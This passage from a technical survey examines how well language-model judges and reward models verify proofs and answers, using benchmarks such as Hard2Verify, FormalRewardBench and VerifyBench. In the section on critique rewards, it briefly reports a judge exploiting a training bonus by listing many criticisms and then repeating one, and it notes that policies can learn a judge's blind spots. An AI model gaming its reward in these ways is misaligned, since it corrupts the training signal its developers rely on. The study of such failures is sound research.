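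ProcessBench scores predicted Hard2Verify scores poorly. On the task of naming the first error, Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0% on ProcessBench but 2.5% on Hard2Verify, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3% and 37.3%. Pandit and colleagues describe such low scores as below random guessing, which they put at 50%. That baseline is right for labelling single steps but too high for naming the first error. A judge that reports an error half the time and then picks one of nine steps at random would get a balanced score of about 10%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is therefore well above chance, and Llama is below it.

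Even GPT-5 often misidentified the first error. It marked at least one step as incorrect in 93.7% of the flawed solutions, but the published averages imply that the first step it marked was the actual first error in only about 68%. In the other solutions it rejected, it either marked a correct step before the first error or missed that error and marked a later step.

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) found a similar gap with inserted errors. They took 450 solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a language model replace one middle step in each with a plausible but illogical version. Three judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the original solutions. One judge, o4-mini, reported errors in 40% of the originals but in only 7% of the entirely correct solutions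 in Hard2Verify. The same judge's leniency can therefore vary between tests, and may depend on the question. Mittal and Arike asked whether steps followed logically from earlier ones, while Pandit and colleagues asked whether they were correct.

The wording of the judges' instructions may also explain some of their leniency on Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues told the judges about inherited errors, but not that a claim without enough support counts as wrong. They read the verdicts of one open judge, Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it repeatedly accepted such claims. In one IMO problem, Gemini showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. Different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x² and 2x are at x = 2, so this step is wrong under any standard. When the gap is milder, a judge that accepts the step may just be less demanding than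 the annotators.

### More reading, more readers

Asking judges to label every step, and taking the first step labelled "wrong" as the answer, raised GPT-5's balanced score for identifying the first error from 69.7% to 75.7% and Gemini's from 52.5% to 62.8%, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2% to 33.6%. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a judge check each one more closely, which helps only if the judge can recognise the errors.

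Longer reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's score on labelling every step from 61.5% at low effort to 74.6% at high effort. But a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly changed its score. Voting doesn't help when most of the verdicts miss the same error.

Another way to combine readings is to count a step as wrong if any of them flags it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, did this with eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on each Hard2Verify solution. They caught around 90% of the wrong steps, compared with 78.7% for a single run of GPT-5. The method also produces more false alarms, so these two figures don't show which is the better judge overall.

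Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured both sides of this tradeoff. They trained a judge on expert labels, had it read each proof eight times, and accepted the proof only if it passed every time. Compared with a single reading, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81.4% to 79.4%. The test had just 94 proofs, so these changes are uncertain.

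### Newer models on harder proofs

Kong and colleagues also tested judges from 2026 on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Hard2Verify marks a solution wrong if any step is wrong, but a proof with a slip in notation may otherwise be sound. Kong and colleagues therefore had experts separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from errors a reader could easily repair, and they counted a proof as invalid only if it contained a fatal error.

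| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 |

These models are much stronger than the ones in Hard2Verify, but the team kept only plausible proofs on which another model's verdict varied across repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about six in ten invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter and rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because of conventional omissions, equivalent wording or notation. Both faults matter in training, because they lead to rewarding bad proofs or withholding reward from good ones.

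Research mathematics is harder still to judge. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a theorem or lemma, with 109 known errors among them. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini had missed roughly 40% of the errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step judge on 21 research proofs. The judge failed to confirm only three of the valid proofs, but it accepted some flawed ones in which false statements looked rigorous and concerned mathematics where the model's knowledge was weak. In such cases, the argument alone doesn't show whether a theorem it cites is true.

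### FormalRewardBench: proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The user writes a theorem as a formal statement, then writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved. Lean accepts the proof only if every change follows its rules and nothing remains to be proved at the end.

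For example, Lean's library contains the lemmas add_zero, which states that n + 0 = n, and zero_add, which states that 0 + n = n. A proof of n + 0 = n that cites zero_add fails, though a human reader might forgive the mix-up because both facts are true and obvious. A proof therefore counts as wrong in FormalRewardBench if Lean rejects it as written, even if the idea behind it is sound. This is a narrower sense of "wrong" than the one in Hard2Verify.

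Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, built 250 pairs from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems stated in Lean. The prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, supplied the correct proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 helped to make five kinds of wrong answer, with 50 pairs of each:

- **One small change:** a correct proof with a single lemma, variable, operator or assumption swapped.
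- **Misleading comments:** a failed proof by a prover, with added comments that justify its reasoning.
- **Python instead of Lean:** a program that computes an answer where the task requires a formal proof.
- **Typical prover mistakes:** a new proof that Claude wrote after being told to make errors common among provers.
- **Long and elaborate:** a long proof with many techniques and intermediate results.

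Except for the Python programs, FormalRewardBench includes only wrong answers that Lean could parse but rejected as proofs. This makes the labels very reliable, but a reward model could still rely on shortcuts, because in most kinds of pairs the two answers come from different models or differ visibly in style. Shortcuts are least likely in the pairs with one small change, where nearly all of the text is identical.

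Some of the errors are natural, not injected. The misleading comments accompany mistakes that provers made without being asked to. The published prompt for the long proofs asks Claude for an elaborate proof, not a wrong one, so those errors also appear to be natural ones that Lean's check detected.

### Scoring proofs singly and in pairs

Ulusan and colleagues use two scoring modes. In one, the judge scores the two proofs separately and succeeds if the correct one scores higher, so a tie counts as a failure. In the other, the judge compares the proofs in both orders and must pick the correct one both times, so a judge that guesses at random each time would succeed on about 25% of pairs.

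Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest accuracy in both modes, 70.1% when scoring proofs singly and 59.8% when comparing them. Its comparison score was lower because the rule was stricter, not because comparing was harder for it. It picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when that proof came first and 69.7% when it came second, an average of 77.4%.

The two-order results vary widely by kind of error:

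| Judge | One small change | Misleading comments | Python instead of Lean | Typical prover mistakes | Long and elaborate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 40 | 38 | 46 | 36 |
| Selene-1-70B (judge model) | 44 | 44 | 96 | 18 | 20 |
| CompassJudger-1-14B (judge model) | 28 | 34 | 100 | 12 | 2 |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B (prover) | 8 | 28 | 46 | 18 | 22 |

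With 50 pairs of each kind, sampling error can reach about 14 points in either direction. Claude's overall score is 59.8%, but its scores on the five kinds average 56.0%, and the two figures should match because every kind has the same number of pairs. Leaving 16 pairs out of the overall score but counting them as failures in the breakdown would explain the gap, since 140 of 234 is 59.8% and 140 of 250 is 56.0%. The same correction reproduces the overall scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two judge models in the table need no correction, so comparing their overall scores with Claude's may favor Claude by about four points.

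CompassJudger recognised every Python program but chose correctly on only 2% of the long proofs, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. It must have favoured the long wrong proof in at least one of the two orders almost every time. The preference for elaborate answers that RM-Bench measures thus also appears in formal mathematics, where a proof's length does not affect its validity.

Even Claude was right in both orders on fewer than half of the pairs with one small change. Claude had also made those changes, which may have raised or lowered its score. The newest models that Ulusan and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, now have successors, so current judges may score higher.

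### Are provers bad judges?

The best specialised prover in the two-order mode, Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, scored 24.4%, about the same as random guessing. Judge models with no special training in Lean scored as high as 44.4%. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that skill at proving doesn't carry over to judging. They suggest that provers are trained on correct proofs and not on finding errors, while judge models learn general evaluation skills from varied preference data.

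A simpler explanation is that the provers can't perform the judging task at all, whatever they know about proofs. They were trained to write Lean code, but here they had to read two candidates and return a verdict. Several results support this explanation.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was choosing the first proof almost regardless of content. Gödel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded on only 46% of the Python pairs, and the older DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on 16%, although telling Python from Lean takes no skill at checking proofs.

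Gödel-Prover-V2-8B failed in both orders on about 85% of pairs, probably because it gave no usable verdict. If it had picked the wrong proof each time, reversing its verdicts would have made it an excellent error detector. Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed in both orders on 98% of pairs. Ulusan and colleagues interpret this as a consistent preference for wrong proofs, but this model too may have given no usable verdict. The format can make even a trained judge fail. Skywork-Critic-8B scored 22.0% when it compared proofs and 0.0% when it scored them one at a time.

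Comparing the probabilities that a prover assigns to the two proofs could separate the explanations, since this requires no written verdict. Another way is to study models that can both prove and judge, as Kong and colleagues did with eleven general models on 31 shared problems. Models that proved more theorems also rejected more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs, with a correlation of −0.49, so skill at proving was only weakly correlated with the balanced score, at 0.21.

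Eleven models are too few to settle the question, especially since some are versions of the same model. Still, the result suggests that skill at proving helps a judge find errors, and that stronger provers lose much of this advantage by being too strict. The skill also doesn't transfer completely to judging, since GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs but accepted 74 proofs that contained such errors. Hard2Verify's ranking also roughly follows mathematical ability, which led Pandit and colleagues to suggest that a model needs some minimum ability to solve problems in order to verify solutions.

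### When a proof checker is enough

If a developer has a formal statement that correctly expresses the intended claim and a formal proof of it, a learned judge is not needed to verify the proof, because Lean checks validity faster and far more reliably than Claude Opus 4.5. The same applies to choosing among formal proofs in best-of-N selection, unless the developer also cares which valid proof is clearest.

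Ulusan and colleagues see another use for a learned reward in training. Lean only passes or fails a proof, so a proof that fails at the last step gets the same zero reward as one that makes no progress. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, the policy model gets no signal about which attempts came closer. A reward model that gave credit for partial progress could provide that signal.

FormalRewardBench doesn't measure this ability. Every pair contains a proof that Lean accepts and an answer that it rejects, so Lean itself would score 100%. A test for the intended use would require the reward model to pick which of two failed proofs needs less work to repair. A model might do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

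Judges remain necessary for mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries cover only part of modern mathematics, and that formalizing a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. As a compromise, they have a language model rewrite an ordinary proof as a set of small modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in plain language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results that module cites are correct.

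In one IMO solution, an earlier result showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. The judge detected the error once the lemma appeared next to the exact result it cited. On 16 research-level proofs, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors that mathematicians had identified as referees in one run with this method, and 54% when it read the original proofs directly.

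A model may repair or distort an argument while rewriting it. Barkallah and colleagues have the model compare the two versions and correct discrepancies, but this comparison also relies on a language model's judgment.

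## VerifyBench and RewardAgent: judging with a reference answer or tools

Most answers don't come with a formal proof that a program could check. A developer can still make judging easier by giving the judge a known correct answer, or by letting it search for facts and run code. With a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, rather than whether a claim is true.

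Suppose a question asks for the polynomial x² + bx + c with roots 1 and −3, and the reference answer is x² + 2x − 3. One model answers (x − 1)(x + 3), which looks different from the reference but is equal to it. Another answers (x + 1)(x − 3), which looks almost the same as the first answer but equals x² − 2x − 3, so it is wrong. A judge can check both answers by multiplying them out and comparing the results with the reference, without solving the original problem.

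Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much easier judging is with a reference answer. They had language models grade answers to hard competition mathematics problems and measured their agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with a reference answer.

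Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, countless graphs are correct, and most of them don't match the reference. Looking for a cycle in the answer is simpler and more accurate than comparing the two graphs.

### How VerifyBench tests matching

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on single answers instead of pairs. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and must decide whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

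VerifyBench takes its questions from 41 public collections of mathematical, logical and general reasoning problems. Llama 3.3 70B sorted them by type of answer, and the team drew 2,000 questions for each of four types: numbers, algebraic expressions, multiple-choice letters and free text. The team left out proofs and open-ended questions because they don't fit this format. Twenty-two models then answered all 8,000 questions. For each question, people labelled four of the answers, two that Llama had marked right and two it had marked wrong. At least two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

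For the hard set, 18 open models wrote about 1.45 million answers, and five strong judges graded them. The team kept answers on which the judges split three to two, and people labelled a sample of those. This left 1,000 answers, 291 right and 709 wrong.

| Judge | Ordinary set | Ordinary set, no reference shown | Hard set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 78.9 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | not given | 72.6 |
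| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0 | 55.4 | 33.9 |
| math-verify (rule-based) | 45.9 | not applicable | 32.5 |

On the ordinary set, having the reference answer helped more than using a larger model. Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% with the reference, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, a far larger model from the same family, scored 80.2% without it.

On the hard set, a judge that called every answer wrong would score 70.9%, so the best result, GPT-4o's 72.6%, is only 17 answers better. The balanced score used in ProcessBench would give that judge a zero, but Yan and colleagues report only accuracy. The way the hard set was selected also limits the scores of the five judges used to select it, including Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Two or three of them were right on each item, so they could average at most 60% unless their verdicts changed when they graded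 the items again.

The average for math-verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions, is misleading too. The program did reasonably well on the kinds of answer it was written for, scoring 83.6% on numbers and 72.0% on expressions, but it scored 19.4% on multiple-choice letters and 8.6% on text. Rejecting every answer would score 50% on the ordinary set, so the program probably gave no usable verdict on most of the text answers.

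Model judges had the most trouble with answers that allow several correct forms. GPT-4o scored 94.8% on numeric answers overall but 87.1% on those with several values, and 78.1% on equations. Judges often rejected a list because its values were in a different order from the reference, or an expression because it wasn't simplified.

### Accepting wrong answers and refusing right ones

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but their effects in training differ. Let a be the share of right answers that a judge accepts, f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and p the share of the policy model's answers that are right. In rejection sampling, if every accepted answer becomes training data, the share of that data that is right is

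p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

For a hard question with p = 0.2, a lenient judge with a = 0.9 and f = 0.1 produces data that is 69% right. A strict judge with a = 0.6 and f = 0.01 produces data that is 94% right but keeps about half as many answers. Losing the right answers it rejects wastes computing time and can tilt the data toward easy questions and familiar formats.

The judges rank differently for reinforcement learning. If an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, right answers average a reward of *a* and wrong answers average *f*. The difference, *a* − *f*, pushes the policy model toward right answers. It is 0.8 for the lenient judge and 0.59 for the strict one, so the lenient judge gives the stronger signal, provided its errors are random.

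A real judge's errors usually follow a pattern that a policy model can learn. If the judge accepts vague answers, or answers that list several possibilities, training will produce more of them and f will rise. If it rejects unsimplified fractions, the model may just learn to simplify them, which does little harm. Chandak and colleagues name vague and multiple answers as a risk but didn't test how robust their judges are to such answers.

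Yan and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem in two mathematics training sets, filtered them with three judges of different quality, and trained models on the solutions each judge accepted. Data filtered by Qwen3-4B produced better models than data filtered by Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 73.1% on the ordinary set. The experiment can't show whether the better judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, rejected fewer right ones, or both.

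The more common type of error seems to depend on whether the judge has a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues found that when two strong judges had no reference, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) reports the same leniency in three languages. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments.

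A judge can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge's grades for legal answers with grades from people who had the official answers. Going by the published figures, the judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the right ones, some because they weren't specific enough.

Incomplete answers make it less clear what counts as a match. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet had access to the reference answers and graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Its agreement with a human grader was 83.9% when both "correct" and "incomplete" counted as a match, and 68.7% when only "correct" did.

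### Who wrote the reference?

A developer without an answer key might ask the judge to write its own reference answer first. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared this with giving the judge no reference and with giving it one written by a person. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers right or wrong. The team dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

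The study reports agreement between judges and people as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The results for GPT-4o show why the author of the reference matters:

| Task | GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own reference | Human-written reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose between two answers | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
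| Choose between two answers | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade one answer | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grade one answer | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o had answered a question wrongly, its own reference didn't help, and in the comparison task it seems to have reduced agreement. The human-written reference restored most of the agreement. Questions that GPT-4o can't answer are also harder to grade, but difficulty can't explain differences within a row, where the questions are the same.

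A person doesn't have to write the reference answer, as long as someone checks it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a κ of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own verified answers, and 0.46 without a reference. The margins of error for the first two scores overlap.

### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human-written references so that they ended in a wrong answer. The judges' agreement with people fell to a κ of 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. A reference from an unrelated question did little harm, with a κ of 0.50. Judges can apparently ignore irrelevant text, but a plausible worked solution with a mistake in it leads them to reject correct answers.

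Such mistakes occur in widely used tests. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those 40 answers had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite failure, in which a judge ignores the reference, in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference. In one case, "Gianluigi Buffon" became either "Jens Lehmann", another goalkeeper, or "Joyce John II", who isn't a footballer. Each reference appeared once with an answer that matched it and once with an answer that didn't, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

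On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because judges rejected answers that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own answer. Lee and colleagues stress that larger models did no better. Extended reasoning seems to help, though. On the same questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49 points without it and 14 with it, and GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on each of the four question sets.

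The two studies seem to conflict on whether judges follow a wrong reference. This is probably because judges can answer simple science questions themselves and overrule the reference, but are less confident about lease accounting and defer to it. Krumdick and colleagues also saw a few cases where a judge identified the error in the reference and graded correctly.

A judge that overrules its reference answer is at fault only if the reference is right. It should follow a reference that is newer than its training data, but ideally object to one that contains a mistake. Lee and colleagues count only following the reference as success. GPT-5 is nearly perfect by that standard, but a judge that follows references so reliably will also reproduce the errors in an answer key.

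### RewardAgent: adding checks to a preference score

For most everyday requests, nobody has written a reference answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built RewardAgent, which collects evidence about each answer and adds it to an ordinary reward model's score:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the score from ArmoRM, the best reward model in the original RewardBench paper, and each aᵢ is the result of one check, between 0 and 1. A language model called the router selects which checks to run based on the prompt. The team set λ and all the weights to 1, so the effect of a failed check depends on the scale of ArmoRM's scores. A wrong answer still gets the higher total if its lead in ArmoRM score is larger than what it loses on the check.

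In the factual check, a language model lists the factual claims on which two answers differ, writes search queries about those differences, gathers evidence, and scores each answer against it. If one answer says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and the other says 1899, the model seeks evidence only about the opening date. This takes much less work than verifying every claim, but the check misses false claims that appear in both answers. The evidence comes from the model's own memory by default, but it can come from Google instead.

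The instruction check covers requirements that a program can test, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. A language model extracts these requirements and writes a Python script for each. If a script crashes, the model gets the error message and revises the script. The score is the share of requirements that the answer meets.

### What each check added

The team tested RewardAgent on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench and IFBench, a new set of 444 pairs about following instructions. GPT-4o mini ran all the steps in the version below. To remove a check, the team replaced it with a score that GPT-4o mini gave the answer directly.

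| Version | RM-Bench chat | JudgeBench knowledge | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both checks | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| No factual check | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| No instruction check | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Neither check | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Correct check always chosen | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

Each check helps on the tests it was built for and does little elsewhere. On RM-Bench, the version that added GPT-4o mini without either check scored about the same as ArmoRM alone (55.7%), so the gain comes from making the model find the differences between the answers and examine them one at a time, even when it relies only on its own memory. This fits the finding on long reports that judges miss errors they could recognise if told where to look.

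The factual check also seems to improve error detection itself. On RM-Bench's chat items, hard accuracy rose from ArmoRM's 34.6% to 60.2%, and normal accuracy from 76.7% to 86.0%. Corrections for style bias barely changed normal accuracy, though those results cover all of RM-Bench, not just chat. With Llama 3 8B in place of GPT-4o mini, normal accuracy rose only to 79.3%, so the method still depends on the model's knowledge.

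Overall, the experiment gave no sign that search made up for missing knowledge. With Google as the source, the GPT-4o mini version fell from 68.2% to 60.7% on JudgeBench, and the Llama version rose from 52.9% to 55.2%. Both got slightly worse on RM-Bench. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant or noisy search results hurt performance. The JudgeBench changes amount to about 12 and 4 pairs out of 154, so they may be partly chance.

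Peng and colleagues then used the Llama version to choose training pairs for Zephyr-7B, a small language model, from answers the model had written itself. Before this training, the model scored 54.8% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Training on ArmoRM's choices lowered the score to 51.6%, while training on RewardAgent's choices raised it slightly to 55.3%. The main benefit of the factual check was therefore avoiding the loss that came with optimizing for preference alone.

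### Giving the judge a source

A poor result with search can mean that the judge found the wrong pages or that it misused the right ones. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) isolated how judges use sources by giving them the source directly. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three runs. When shown the passages, the judge pointed to a range in them of $100 to $300 per square foot.

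LLM-AggreFact is a collection of claims labelled against source texts. Without the source, three judges had accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7%, averaged over right and wrong claims, where guessing gives 50%. With the source, they reached 77.5% to 79.5%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the weakest judge with the source beat the strongest without it.

Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors that judges found by only 2 to 5 points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length did more damage, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. If the same holds for judges that search, a misleading page would do more harm than many irrelevant ones.

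A reference answer can also mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues found that, for news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the article erased 82% of the improvement in precision (the share of complaints that point to a real error) that came from showing the article. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so a difference from the reference isn't necessarily an error. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, avoids this problem by having its judge check answers against evidence from the relevant date instead of against its reference response.

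Many questions have no single correct answer to compare a response against. When Chandak and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, they had to drop more than half because, without the choices, the questions were too vague or allowed several answers. The remaining questions were skewed toward science and engineering. Running code helps check programs and word counts, but not claims about why a war began.

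Even when a reference answer or source exists, these experiments mostly measure agreement with it. Human graders compared answers to Chandak and colleagues' science questions with the answer key, and the labels in LLM-AggreFact show whether the source supports a claim. If the key or source is wrong, a judge that rejects a true answer is scored as correct.

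## Right verdicts for wrong reasons: two studies of judges' explanations

A judge that chooses between two answers is right half the time by luck, so its accuracy doesn't show how often it found the error. Suppose that a judge either spots the deciding flaw or flips a coin. If it spots the flaw in a share q of pairs, then

accuracy = q + (1 − q) / 2

A judge with 80% accuracy would have found the flaw in only 60% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses.

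Surface cues can also produce correct verdicts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Jianlin Chen, Wenhui Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. The classifiers picked the answer labeled as better in 62.4% of pairs from RewardBench 2 and 54.7% of pairs from RM-Bench, although they could not check facts.

LLM judges write reasons for their verdicts, so researchers can check whether the reasons mention the flaw. Two teams at the Chinese company Alibaba did this in early 2026.

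### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses HelpSteer3, a public collection of comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers and explained why. One example asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The first answer lists economic crisis, inequality and Enlightenment ideas, while the second mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge correctly prefers the first, but its explanation describes both answers as factually correct and cites the first answer's structure as a strength. In the human critique, the second answer is described as historically inaccurate.

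To compare critiques on a large scale, the team had a language model extract the main arguments from the human's and the judge's critiques and match the two sets. The similarity score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the same kind of average as ProcessBench's balanced score.

Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match a human one, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the judge also makes. If a person gives two arguments and the judge gives three, one of which matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and similarity is 0.4. In training, the team counted a critique as sound only if its similarity was above 0.5.

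| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with a flawed critique | Share expected from coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 65.0 | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4 | 33.6 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1 | 26.1 | 21.8 |

The last column follows from the formula above and isn't in the paper. Luck could explain most of Gemini's flawed critiques. Claude's share of flawed critiques is about nine points higher than luck predicts, so it may often have relied on something other than the flaw people noticed, possibly a different flaw. RM-R1's share is lower than predicted, which suggests that many of its wrong verdicts were misjudgements rather than guesses.

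Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the matching, including for its own critiques. The team checked this method against only 49 critiques that people had labelled as right or wrong. Gemini agreed with 92% of the labels when it compared a critique's main argument with that of the human critique, but with only 73% when it graded the critique without seeing the human one. Having a human critique to compare against improved its judgments, as reference answers do for judges.

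The same mismatch was very rare when models solved problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. Bad reasoning seldom leads to the right mathematics answer because the answer can be almost any number or expression, whereas a verdict has only two possible values. The contrast is probably weaker on harder problems, such as the Olympiad-level ones in ProcessBench, where right answers often came from flawed solutions.

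### Adding the critique to the reward

Developers often train generative reward models only on whether their verdicts are correct, which also rewards lucky guesses. Zongqi Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the critique was sound, and 0 for any wrong verdict. Only 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, the team trained a second model to predict the bonus and kept updating that model as the judge's writing changed.

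The judge soon learned to exploit the bonus. When the team rewarded recall alone, the judge listed as many criticisms as possible. With the balanced score, it eventually repeated the same criticism, so the team had to instruct the matching model to check for repetition.

For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the average of the seven scores it lists.) Most of these sets measure preferences. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 57.6%.

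The best evidence that the bonus improved judgments of correctness comes from programming. A small language model solved 77.1% of the tasks in HumanEval+ with a single attempt. When the judge trained only on verdicts chose the best of eight attempts, the rate fell to 75.0%, but when the judge trained with the bonus chose, it rose to 86.0%. The difference was smaller on MATH-500, where the rates were 66.0% and 67.6%. The team also used each judge to train a policy model. The policy trained with the bonus judge won an average of 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4% across four other LLM judges, although its answers were shorter.

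### Counting the reasons that match

Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the human reasons a judge finds. They had GPT-5 split the written reasons for 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons into separate points, between three and seven for each comparison. The judge under test lists five reasons before its verdict. Another language model then matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average over all comparisons of

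total score of the matches / number of human reasons

Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad remark can't count several times.

One prompt asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called "Tips". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same answer as the human annotators. The annotators gave four reasons, including that the rejected answer never names the game and exceeds the limit. The o3 model identified three of the four, including these two, and scored 75%. The o3-mini model scored zero because it praised the preferred answer for its emojis and gave it credit for the label "Under 100 Characters" instead of counting the characters.

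Across the whole set, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in a similar way. The best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The paper calls the problem "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model hiding its aims, but these results show only that a judge can be right for poor reasons.

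In training, the team multiplied agreement on reasons by correctness:

reward = average precision × correctness

Correctness is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. Average precision is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and lists them earlier. Each matched reason has a precision, which is the share of reasons up to that point in the judge's list that match. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human reasons.

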